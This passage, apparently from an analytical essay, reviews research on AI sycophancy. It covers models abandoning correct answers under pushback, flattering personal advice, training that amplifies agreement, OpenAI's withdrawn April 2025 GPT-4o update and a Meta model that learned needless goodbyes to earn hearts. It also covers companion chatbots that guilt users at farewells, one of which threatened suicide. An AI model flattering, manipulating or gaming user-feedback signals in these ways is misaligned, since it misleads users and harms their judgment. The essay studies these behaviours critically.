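Suppose the assistant is 90% confident in its warning, or odds of 9 to 1, and users object twice as often when it is wrong as when it is right. An objection then lowers the odds to 4.5 to 1, or about 82%, so the assistant should be a little less confident but keep the warning. If the traveler instead writes that the airline has just moved the second flight back an hour, the assistant should drop the warning, because users are far more than twice as likely to write that when the warning is wrong as when it is right.

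*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes factual sycophancy in Bayesian terms, as moving toward the user's belief further than the evidence justifies. It acknowledges that the quantities in Bayes' rule are usually unknown in a real conversation. Researchers can still test one of the rule's predictions without them, that the same objection should overturn a firmly held answer less often than a loosely held one.

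Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, ran such a test on small open models. After a model answered a multiple-choice question correctly, they sent it the message "I think the answer is X," where X was a wrong option. They measured the firmness of the model's original answer by how much more probable it was than the alternative. The chat versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral abandoned nearly all of even their firmest answers, and OLMo 2 abandoned all of its firmest. Only Qwen2.5 behaved roughly as the rule predicts, abandoning almost all of its least firm answers and about a quarter of its firmest. Yao and colleagues call the usual pattern compliance, which seems fair, since the other models gave way almost regardless of how firm their answers were.

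*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* treats agreement as sycophantic only if the model answers correctly when the question is neutral. This rules out plain errors, such as an assistant saying that 35 minutes is plenty of time no matter who asks.

### Flattery in personal advice

Questions about relationships and quarrels rarely have a known answer, so *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares models' advice with people's. The benchmark builds on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image that a person wants to keep up in front of others. It defines social sycophancy as protecting the user's face too much and measures four forms of it: validating the user's feelings or perspective, avoiding direct guidance, accepting the user's framing of the problem, and siding with the user in a moral conflict whichever side the user is on.

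One study tested 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, on 3,027 requests for advice. The models validated the user in 72% of answers, compared with 22% for people. They avoided direct guidance in 84% of answers, compared with 21% for people, and accepted the user's framing in 88%, compared with 60% for people.

Some of this gap is a difference in manners. People who answer strangers online can be blunt, and few users would want an assistant to copy them. The test of moral conflicts avoids this problem. It uses 1,591 posts from the Reddit forum AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong; in these posts, readers had sided with the writer. GPT-4o then retold each story from the other person's point of view, so a model with a consistent standard should not clear both narrators.

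On average, the models cleared both sides in 48% of cases. The rate was 15% for Claude and Gemini, 22% for GPT-5 and 68% for the smallest Llama model. These rates may be somewhat too high because the models had to choose between two verdicts and could not answer that nobody was at fault. Retelling a story may also make its new narrator look better. But every model chose between the same two verdicts on the same stories, so the test probably does not explain a gap as wide as that between 15% and 68%.

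In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied how such answers affect the people who read them. They first found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, which appears to be a gap in percentage points, not a ratio. For ordinary advice questions, the paper labels each model's result as a difference from a human rate of 39%, and the average difference is 48, so the models would have endorsed about 87% of the actions. The models also endorsed the writer in 51% of AmITheAsshole posts where readers had found the writer at fault. The rate was 47% for descriptions of harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

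Three experiments followed, with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a model set up to either endorse their behavior or disapprove of it.

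In the imagined conflicts, people who received the endorsement felt 62% and 43% more in the right, and were 28% and 21% less willing to apologize, make amends or change their behavior. In the live chats about real conflicts, they felt 25% more in the right, a difference of about one point on a seven-point scale, and were 10% less willing to take those steps, a difference of about half a point. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsement.

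Yet participants rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the endorsing model more and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. The endorsing replies therefore fit the definition of an approval-seeking distortion.

One experiment also varied the tone of the replies, making some warm and humanlike and others neutral and machinelike. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. This supports the distinction between courtesy and sycophancy, since the harm came from the endorsement. In another experiment, participants were told that either a person or an AI had written the reply. They trusted replies attributed to an AI less, but the endorsement in those replies swayed them just as much.

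The experiments compare endorsement with disapproval, so they can't show how much of the difference came from flattery raising people's opinion of themselves and how much from criticism lowering it. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because participants often took neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault. Some of those 800 people were presumably in the right, and for them the disapproving model gave the worse advice. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem and produced larger effects. All three experiments measured the intentions of people in the United States soon after a single exchange.

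### How training can amplify a small tilt

A participant who scores a flattering reply higher is doing what a rater does in preference training, and the usual explanation of sycophancy is based on such ratings. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analyzed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. They concluded that such judgments probably drive sycophancy in part. Ye and colleagues found that 89% of the experts they surveyed agreed that preference learning is the main cause. OpenAI's withdrawal of an overly flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 also seemed consistent with this explanation.

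The raters' preference doesn't have to be strong, because training can enlarge it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the mathematics, but a case with two possible answers and illustrative numbers is enough to follow the argument.

Suppose an assistant can either agree with the user or not, the two answers are equally good, and raters pick the agreeing one 56% of the time. The developer trains a second model to give each answer a score, called a reward. Under the standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, the raters' choices depend only on the gap Δ between the two rewards:

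0.56 = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

Solving for the gap gives e^Δ = 0.56/0.44, so Δ = ln(0.56/0.44) ≈ 0.24.

Next, the developer tunes the assistant to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving away from its original behavior. Let q be the probability that the assistant agrees, which starts at 0.5, and let λ be the strength of the penalty. Training then seeks the q that maximizes

qΔ − λ [ q ln(q/0.5) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/0.5) ]

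The first term is the extra reward earned by agreeing. The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. At the maximum the derivative with respect to q is zero, so

Δ − λ ln(q/(1 − q)) = 0, and therefore q/(1 − q) = e^(Δ/λ)

With λ = 0.1, the odds of agreeing are e^2.4, or about 11 to 1, so the assistant agrees about 92% of the time (q ≈ 0.92), even though the raters whose choices trained it favored agreement 56% of the time.

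This happens because tuning favors the answer with the higher reward rather than matching the raters' proportions. Only a penalty strength of 1 would reproduce their 56%. At 0.5 the assistant agrees 62% of the time, and at 0.05 it agrees 99% of the time. If raters instead chose the agreeing answer 44% of the time, a penalty of 0.1 would reduce agreement to 8%. With the original 56% preference and the same 0.1 penalty, an assistant that agreed only 1% of the time before tuning would reach about 10%, because tuning multiplies the odds of agreement by 11.

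Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited rating data and perfect tuning, which real training lacks, so they also tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers earned a higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Choosing the best-scoring answer from larger and larger pools made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the others.

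Real preference data favor agreeable answers by about as much as assumed above. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how agreeable the answers were in three datasets of human choices. In HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected from paid raters, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time. The figure was also 59% for Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on answers, but 52% for Community Alignment, which gathers ratings from five countries.

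The calculation used two equally good answers, but in these pairs one answer may have been better in other ways. The preference for agreement was also often largest where the user's claim was valid and agreement was appropriate. When users made invalid claims about moral and interpersonal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, while Community Alignment raters leaned slightly against it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too simple to say that raters like agreement. They add that even well-judged ratings could teach a model to associate agreement itself with reward, if most users in the data happen to be right.

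### Testing the explanation stage by stage

The calculation shows what preference training could do. To find out what it did in practice, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy before and after each stage of training. This requires intermediate versions of a model, which few developers release. They used three model families whose developers do: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion). The table gives their scores in percent, where higher means more sycophantic. The last column is the change from preference training, in percentage points.

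| Benchmark | Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answers under pressure | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | −5.4 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | +3.3 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | −5.8 |
| Agrees with the user's opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 0.0 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | +2.2 |
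| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | +7.2 |
| Flatters in personal advice (ELEPHANT) | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | −2.4 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | +4.0 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | −0.8 |

Preference training raised the score in 4 of the 9 comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Across all nine, the increases and decreases nearly cancel. After supervised fine-tuning, every model already scored at least 92% of what it would score after preference training. In personal advice, supervised fine-tuning added 27 to 35 points, far more than any later training stage.

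The 92% figure slightly understates how much the later stage added. A model that ignored the user's views would score about 50 on the opinion benchmark, so its tilt toward those views is the amount above 50. By that measure, Tülu 3 had 83% of its eventual tilt after fine-tuning. The benchmarks also show different patterns in the earlier stages. Base models were the worst at defending correct answers, and all three families were better at it after fine-tuning. The largest late increase, 11.7 points on OLMo 3's agreement with opinions, came after preference training, in a final stage that rewards answers a program can check. There is no obvious reason for that stage to encourage agreement.

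Yang and colleagues then looked for the source in the training data. They identified a pattern of internal activity that separates agreeing answers from disagreeing ones and measured how strongly each training example produced it. Fine-tuning and preference examples scored about the same on average in two of the three model families, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. In every family, the four highest-scoring datasets came from fine-tuning. These datasets tended to contain personas, subjective topics and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun".

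Yang and colleagues infer from this that developers' decisions about data may be more responsible for sycophancy than users' preferences are. Developers selected the fine-tuning examples and, as the researchers note, also tend to gain from the engagement that sycophantic models attract. The study has no evidence about motive, though. A developer might include cheerful conversations simply because they make an assistant pleasant to use.

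Other work on the same models partly supports and partly undermines this inference. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that preference training raised OLMo 3's rate of abandoning correct answers from 12% to 32%. Yang and colleagues saw a rise of only 3.3 points, perhaps because their test was different. Blank and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and simple pushback, while Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that escalated to arguments and citations. OLMo 3 abandoned 60% of its correct answers under those rebuttals before preference training, which left less room for an increase.

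Hardly any of OLMo 3's preference examples show a user disputing a fact, and none shows the model wrongly giving in. Blank and colleagues traced the model's tendency to give in to the models that wrote the examples. For half of the data, a large model wrote every preferred answer and a small one wrote every rejected answer, and the large model was 22.5 times as likely to give in under pressure. Training on this half alone produced a model that gave in 35% of the time. When the researchers made the small model's answers the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone produced less than half of the increase. Preference training can have a large effect with fewer examples because it teaches the contrast between two answers.

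This result contradicts Yang and colleagues about which stage matters in OLMo 3, but agrees that developers' choices matter, since a developer picked the two models. Developers also choose the automated judges. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against judging instructions that stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy, the rate of inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher than with instructions that played them down. They had searched for values likely to have this effect, and values chosen at random sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

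Part of the dispute over stages comes from treating different kinds of sycophancy as one. Yao and colleagues found that every base model they tested already shifted toward an answer suggested in the question, and shifted further when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But base models mostly did not give up an answer after a bare "Are you sure?", a behavior that appeared from fine-tuning onward. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, likewise found that base models generally cave much less. The base models in the table may have scored high because the rebuttals gave them arguments to follow as well as expressing displeasure.

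The wider inference about users' preferences has a more serious weakness, which is that hardly any users' preferences went into these models. According to Blank and colleagues, OLMo 3's preference data came almost entirely from other models, and a GPT model judged all of Tülu 3's. The comparison therefore tests a training method and provides little evidence about what happens when a company trains on ratings from the people who use its assistant. Users' preferences may also have entered earlier, because large commercial models that had already been through preference training generated much of the fine-tuning data. Some of the flattery that Yang and colleagues attribute to fine-tuning could therefore have come from people's ratings. They acknowledge this, and that models of 3 to 8 billion parameters may not represent larger ones. To test the usual explanation directly, a company would have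 to compare its own assistant before and after training on its users' ratings.

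## When flattery pays the deployer

Suppose the travel assistant praises the traveler's 6 a.m. flight, and the traveler enjoys the praise enough to renew a $20 monthly subscription. That flattery is both an approval-seeking distortion and a deployer-serving one. A bolder claim is that all sycophancy is really deployer-serving, because assistants flatter people for the money it brings in. The argument has four steps:

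1. Users prefer sycophantic answers.
2. People use an assistant more when they prefer its answers.
3. More use brings the deployer more revenue.
4. Deployers can see this and leave the sycophancy in place.

The best-documented case is an update to ChatGPT that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days.

### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI trained updates to it with reinforcement learning, scoring each answer on signals such as correctness, safety and whether users liked it. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and made changes involving memory and fresher data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial alone, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

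The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations and in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given a new version with those of other users. None of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

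Four OpenAI employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that users of the winning version, known internally as HH, were also more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. OpenAI says its A/B tests measure "usage patterns", among other things, but explains the launch by saying that users liked the model.

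Users complained as soon as HH reached everyone. When one of them mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night, April 27, and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

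The version OpenAI restored, a late-March update called GG, was also sycophantic, though OpenAI described it as more balanced. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to restore an earlier version because it would lose GG's gains in math, science and coding.

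### How well the argument holds up

People prefer flattering answers, at least at first. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated endorsing replies higher, and OpenAI's test users liked HH. Yet HH drew ridicule within two days of its release. The people who complained may have been unusually vocal, while most users were content. Or people may enjoy praise at first but tire of it with repetition, which fits OpenAI's admission that it had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Either way, a preference measured over a few answers is weak evidence of what people want from an assistant they use for a year.

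Some evidence suggests that pleasing answers increase use. OpenAI showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and trained GPT-4o on their choices, according to Schechner, Jin and Hagey's *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* (2025), a Wall Street Journal report. Early versions that relied heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but daily use rose so much that a person who worked on the model told the Journal it was "like a 'wow' bump". People apparently came back for something other than better reasoning, which may have been flattery but could also have been warmth or a livelier style.

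An experiment at Meta shows that a model can also win more approval while doing less to keep people using it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes three versions of a chat model that differed only in how strongly training rewarded answers likely to get a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can leave on a message. Researchers tested each version on at least a million real prompts. The version with the strongest reward got 28% more hearts than the version with none, but its helpfulness score was 16% lower. It was more cheerful, but it also began ending conversations for no reason, with phrases like "bye, sending love!" It had learned to do this because users tend to leave a heart as they sign off. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions, which would normally help keep people on an app.

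The link from use to revenue is plausible but loose. Subscribers who lose interest cancel, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) reports that subscriber defection was still a challenge for OpenAI in April 2026. But every extra conversation uses computing power, and a free user who sees no ads brings in no direct revenue. A company may still want such users because they might pay later. Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* recounts that in a "code red" memo in December 2025, Altman was willing to delay work on advertising to improve ChatGPT and asked for "better use of user signals".

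Sycophancy can also cost a deployer money through scandal. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits, and the Times had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. These costs could outweigh the gains from a good deal of extra use, but they are hard to see in the user numbers. OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users at the time of the April update, and the figure had reached 800 million by November. Nobody knows what the figure would have been without the bad publicity, but the growth is discouraging for anyone who expects lost trust to discipline a deployer.

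The claim that deployers knowingly leave sycophancy in place is the hardest to establish, but some evidence supports it. OpenAI released HH although its tone team objected, and then fell back on another sycophantic version. Schechner and colleagues also report that GPT-4o's success with users led engineers to keep relying on user signals in later updates, despite earlier warnings from some staff. In October 2025, after OpenAI had made the less validating GPT-5 its default model, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the new version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

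But OpenAI's published rules already forbade sycophancy because it "erodes trust", as Fortune noted during the April episode, and the company withdrew a version that did well on its own metrics. It also released GPT-5, and in February 2026 it planned to retire GPT-4o despite protests from people who had grown attached to it. Retiring GPT-4o may have had little effect on use, since only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used it daily, according to Fortune (2026). Together, these choices suggest that OpenAI didn't care only about use, though it would not have released HH if it hadn't cared about use at all.

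AI companies' internal records could provide more evidence on whether flattery is profitable. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), a list of questions for these companies, asks whether they have compared sycophantic and non-sycophantic versions to see which keeps more users or converts more of them to paid plans. It also asks whether the executives responsible for sycophancy earn more when use grows.

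Even if all four steps held for ChatGPT, they would not hold for every assistant. Yang and colleagues found plenty of flattery in OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that has no subscriptions to sell to the model's users. Some of that flattery may have come from the commercial models used to write part of its training data, but it still earns the institute nothing, so not all sycophancy serves the deployer. This doesn't rule out the narrower claim that commercial deployers have a reason to tolerate flattery that training produces anyway.

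### When an error becomes disloyalty

Tolerating flattery can be a mistake or a betrayal, and Lange distinguishes them by what a company measures and why it fails to correct a problem. He divides the measures into three kinds:

- *Benefit* signals track whether the assistant actually helped, such as whether the traveler made the connection. Training on them is what loyalty to the user requires.
- *Satisfaction* metrics, such as thumbs-up clicks, stand in for the user's interest imperfectly. Relying on them is at first a failure of competence. It can become disloyalty when the company knows that the metric is misleading and leaves the problem alone because fixing it would cost engagement.
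- *Engagement* metrics tied to retention or revenue create a conflict of interest from the start, because the company has its own stake in the number.

Lange holds that acting under such a conflict is wrong even if it harms no user. He compares it to a trustee investing a trust's money in a venture she personally profits from. She has breached her duty even if the venture succeeds, because the beneficiary was entitled to a judgment that her own profit could not sway.

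By this standard, adding the thumbs-up signal was an error of competence, made less excusable by the tone team's warning. Keeping GG is a borderline case. OpenAI knew GG was sycophantic but reportedly kept it for its technical skill, not for engagement, so the decision doesn't clearly meet Lange's condition for disloyalty. Continuing to rely on user signals because they had made GPT-4o popular comes closer to meeting it. If daily returns helped HH win its A/B test, there was a conflict of interest before anyone knew about the flattery.

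The three kinds overlap more in practice than Lange's scheme suggests. Meta's researchers justified using Love reactions, a satisfaction metric, partly by noting that they correlate with long-term retention. Return visits can also be evidence of benefit. OpenAI's spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company watches them because they show ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". But people also return to slot machines, so a company that cites return visits as proof of benefit needs other evidence that users are better off.

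### Companions that resist a goodbye

Flattery can keep people using an assistant, but so can tactics that don't please them. The clearest evidence comes from companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) used GPT-4o to play the user in short conversations with chatbots on six popular apps, ending each with a goodbye. On five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies to the goodbye used emotional manipulation, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies in 200 attempts.

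To test whether these replies keep people chatting, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then send it a farewell. People who got a polite goodbye stayed another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. Those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Those told that the chatbot existed only for them and needed them stayed 42 seconds.

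Enjoyment explained none of these increases. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger led people to write more in all the manipulative conditions, often to tell the chatbot off. About three quarters of the people who wrote back repeated that they were leaving. In a later experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to quit the app and criticize it to others, especially when the language was needy or coercive. These replies therefore belong in the same category as the assistant that interrupts a purchase to push a partner's ticket, since they may profit the deployer, at least for a few minutes, without winning the user's approval.

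Longer relationships can produce more extreme behavior. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, and collected chat excerpts from most of them. The companions coaxed users to keep talking and claimed to need their care, and one threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. Chen and Hiniker recruited partly among people who had posted about their relationships online, so the study doesn't establish how common this behavior is.

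Both studies connect this behavior to the apps' need for revenue, but a clingy reply is weak evidence of a company's intentions. On Character.ai, users create the characters, so another user may have written a possessive one. A model could also have picked up the habit from romantic fiction. Flourish is a useful contrast, but it differs from the other apps in its focus on wellness as well as in its finances. Features that someone at the company had to decide to build are stronger evidence of intent, because a language model could not produce them by accident. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, found that Replika, Linky and Paradot give users in-app currency for opening the app each day, and that Linky and Paradot also give it for turning on notifications.

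### Two tests of where a behavior comes from

To help separate commercial causes from approval-seeking ones, we can ask whether the behavior would continue if it earned the deployer nothing, and whether it would continue if nobody measured the user's reaction through ratings, clicks or return visits. The table applies both questions to three examples.

| Behavior | If it earned the deployer nothing | If nobody measured users' reactions |
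|---|---|---|
| Recommending the partner's $430 flight | Would probably stop | Would continue |
| The Meta model's needless goodbyes | Would probably continue | Would mostly stop |
| GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 | Would still arise, but OpenAI might not have released it | Would be weaker, but probably not gone |

Without the airline's commission, the travel company would have no reason to tell the assistant to favor the $430 flight. The commission doesn't depend on users' reactions, so the company would still have that reason if nobody measured those reactions.

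Meta's researchers effectively ran the measurement test for the goodbyes. The version trained without the Love reward used the word "bye" in 0.72% of its responses, compared with 2.8% for the version with the strongest reward. Money is unlikely to have caused the goodbyes directly, because a chatbot that ends conversations early gives people less reason to stay. But it may have influenced Meta's decision to use a signal that correlates with retention. A charity might have chosen a different signal and avoided the problem.

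GPT-4o's flattery gives a mixed result because OpenAI decided separately how to train the model and whether to release it. A charity that trained on the same clicks would have produced much the same model. It would have had less reason to care that HH brought people back daily, so it might have listened to its tone team. But it might still have released HH because people liked it, which is the reason OpenAI gave. Without a record of users' reactions, OpenAI would have had no thumbs-up signal to add, though some flattery would probably have remained from fine-tuning examples and paid raters. The commercial argument is therefore more convincing about why a company keeps a flattering model than about how the model came to flatter.

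### Subscriptions, advertising and the incentive to flatter

A deployer's gain from flattery also depends on how it makes money. A $20 subscription brings in the same amount whether the user sends ten messages or a thousand, so the deployer mainly wants the user to renew. Advertising can bring in more the longer the user keeps talking, which gives the deployer a reason to prolong conversations.

Many platforms now do both. In Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, a single platform offers a menu of plans, each with an answer quality q, an amount of advertising α between 0 and 1, and a price T. Users differ in how much they value quality, a number θ between 0 and 1 that the platform cannot observe. A user's benefit from a plan is

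θq(1 − δα) − T

where δ is the share of quality that full advertising destroys, for example by biasing recommendations or making people wary of sharing information. The platform's profit from that user is

T + λqα + r(α − α²/2) − βq²/2

The term λqα means better answers make ads more valuable, perhaps because a richer conversation reveals more about what the user wants to buy. The next term is the advertising revenue that doesn't depend on quality, and the last is the cost of computing, which rises faster and faster as quality improves. Ji and colleagues assume the platform has no competitors and commits to its menu, and that users know what they are getting.

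This example assumes that users are spread evenly across θ, with illustrative values of δ = 0.5, λ = 0.2, r = 0.1 and β = 1. A platform that sold only subscriptions would give useful service to the top half of users, and adding advertising would extend it to the top 70%. Users between the 30th and 70th percentiles would see the full amount of advertising, those between the 70th and about the 84th would see less, and the rest would see none.

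The newly served users gain, but users on the ad-free plan lose. Advertising makes the middle plans worse than they would be under subscriptions alone. Because ad-free users then have a poorer alternative, the platform can charge them more for the same service. Ji and colleagues find that a moderate limit on advertising can be better for users overall than either a ban or no limit.

If users know a plan's quality, as assumed, flattery can't make its answers seem better than they are. Relaxing that assumption gives a rough idea of the incentive to flatter. If flattery costs nothing and raises the apparent quality of every answer slightly, by s, a user with θ = 0.9 on the ad-free plan would be willing to pay 0.9s more. A user with θ = 0.4 who sees full advertising would be willing to pay 0.4 × 0.5 × s = 0.2s more, and would bring in another 0.2s from advertisers if apparent quality makes ads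 as valuable as real quality does. In this example, the platform gains more from flattering the subscriber who sees no ads.

The exact amounts depend on the chosen values, but an ad-free plan clearly does not remove the incentive. ChatGPT had no ads when OpenAI released HH, and got them only nine months later. Removing ads should do more to discourage tactics that only prolong a conversation, such as the companions' pleas, because a few more minutes from a subscriber bring in no extra money that day. The apps that De Freitas and colleagues studied only partly fit this prediction. PolyBuzz and Talkie, which carry ads, had the highest rates of manipulative farewells, at 59% and 57%. But Chai also carries ads, and its rate was 13.5%, well below Replika's 31% and Character.ai's 26.5%. The researchers did not list either of those two among the apps with ads.

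## Whether the two distortions compound or offset

An assistant can flatter a traveler and steer them toward a partner airline in the same conversation. The two distortions *compound* when together they harm the user more than either would alone, and they *offset* when one reduces the harm from the other. Which happens depends partly on whether the user already wants what the deployer is selling and partly on whether they believe the assistant.

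### Two pulls on one recommendation

The traveler now asks how much to spend on a hotel in Denver. With full information they would choose a $150 room. Let x be the price the assistant recommends, in tens of dollars above $150, so that x = 0 is the best answer and x = 6 means a $210 room. On the same scale, u is the price the traveler already leans toward and o is the price the deployer wants. The assistant chooses x to minimize

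x² + a(x − u)² + b(x − o)²

The first term is the penalty for bad advice, the second for disagreeing with the traveler, and the third for disappointing the deployer. The weights a and b set the strength of the approval pull and the commercial pull relative to accuracy. At the minimum, the derivative 2x + 2a(x − u) + 2b(x − o) is zero, so

x = (au + bo) / (1 + a + b)

The table works out three cases with both weights set to 1. Removing a pull means setting its weight to 0.

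| Traveler leans toward | Deployer wants | Both pulls | Approval pull alone | Commercial pull alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $210 (u = 6) | $210 (o = 6) | $190 (x = 4) | $180 (x = 3) | $180 (x = 3) |
| $210 (u = 6) | $90 (o = −6) | $150 (x = 0) | $180 (x = 3) | $120 (x = −3) |
| $150 (u = 0) | $210 (o = 6) | $170 (x = 2) | $150 (x = 0) | $180 (x = 3) |

In the top row, the traveler is drawn to an expensive room and the deployer earns more on expensive rooms, so the distortions compound. If harm grows with the square of the error, as in the first term, each distortion alone does 9 units of harm and the two together do 16. The total is less than the sum of 18 because both distortions move the answer toward $210 and neither can move it past that.

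In the middle row, the deployer's partner is a budget chain with $90 rooms, and the two distortions cancel out. The traveler gets the right advice even though the assistant has both faults, and fixing only one of them would make the advice wrong by $30.

In the bottom row, the traveler is well informed. The deployer's influence alone would have moved the answer to $180, but the assistant's wish to please the traveler holds it to $170. The approval pull moves the answer from $180 toward whatever price the traveler has in mind, so with these weights it helps anyone who leans toward less than $180, even if they don't know the right price. Someone who leans toward $170, for example, gets an answer of about $177.

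A commercial incentive can protect users from flattery in the same way. If hotels pay commission only on completed stays, and guests who overspend tend to cancel, the deployer might want to sell the $150 room too. The assistant would then recommend a $170 room to a traveler who wanted the $210 one, whereas flattery alone would have led it to recommend a $180 room.

### When there is nothing to average

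Opposed distortions protect the user only when the good answer lies between the bad ones, as it can with a hotel price, and many choices have no middle option. If the three flights from the earlier example are scored by how well they serve the traveler, the $240 flight might score 3, while the 6 a.m. flight with the tight connection and the partner's $430 flight score 1 each. The traveler's evident hope adds 3 to the 6 a.m. flight, and the commission adds 3 to the $430 one. The best flight then loses to both, 4 to 3. With only one of the distortions present, it would still lose, 4 to 3, to the flight that distortion favors.

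The two distortions may also concern different things. An assistant can agree with everything the traveler believes about Denver restaurants and still sell them the $430 flight, and the agreement about restaurants does nothing to correct the flight recommendation. The traveler's leaning may also change over time. If a deployer gradually teaches its users to like expensive hotels, u drifts toward o, and distortions that used to offset each other start to compound.

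The weights of 1 are arbitrary, and estimating them for a real assistant is a separate problem. The most serious omission, though, is the traveler's reaction, because the model treats a recommendation as if the traveler had already booked it.

### Flattery that makes steering work

Steering costs the user nothing if they ignore it. A better measure of the harm is

expected harm = cost of the steered choice × chance that the user follows the advice

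Flattery can raise the second factor even when it has nothing to do with the purchase. Suppose 40% of travelers would follow a recommendation for the $430 flight and so overpay by $190. The expected harm is $76 per traveler. If praise for their itinerary, harmless by itself, raises the rate to 55%, the expected harm becomes $104.50. These rates are invented, but any increase in the rate would raise the harm. The two distortions together do more harm here than the sum of their separate harms, whereas in the hotel model they did less, because here the trust that flattery creates makes travelers more likely to follow the steering.

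Trust also makes users follow good advice more often. Suppose that following an honest recommendation saves a traveler $50 on average and following a steered one still costs $190. If the assistant steers in 10% of conversations, following its advice saves $26 on average, so flattery that leads people to follow it more often leaves them better off. If it steers in 30%, following its advice costs $22 on average, and the same flattery hurts them. The break-even rate with these figures is about 21%. A user who trusts the assistant because it is pleasant cannot tell whether it steers more or less often than that.

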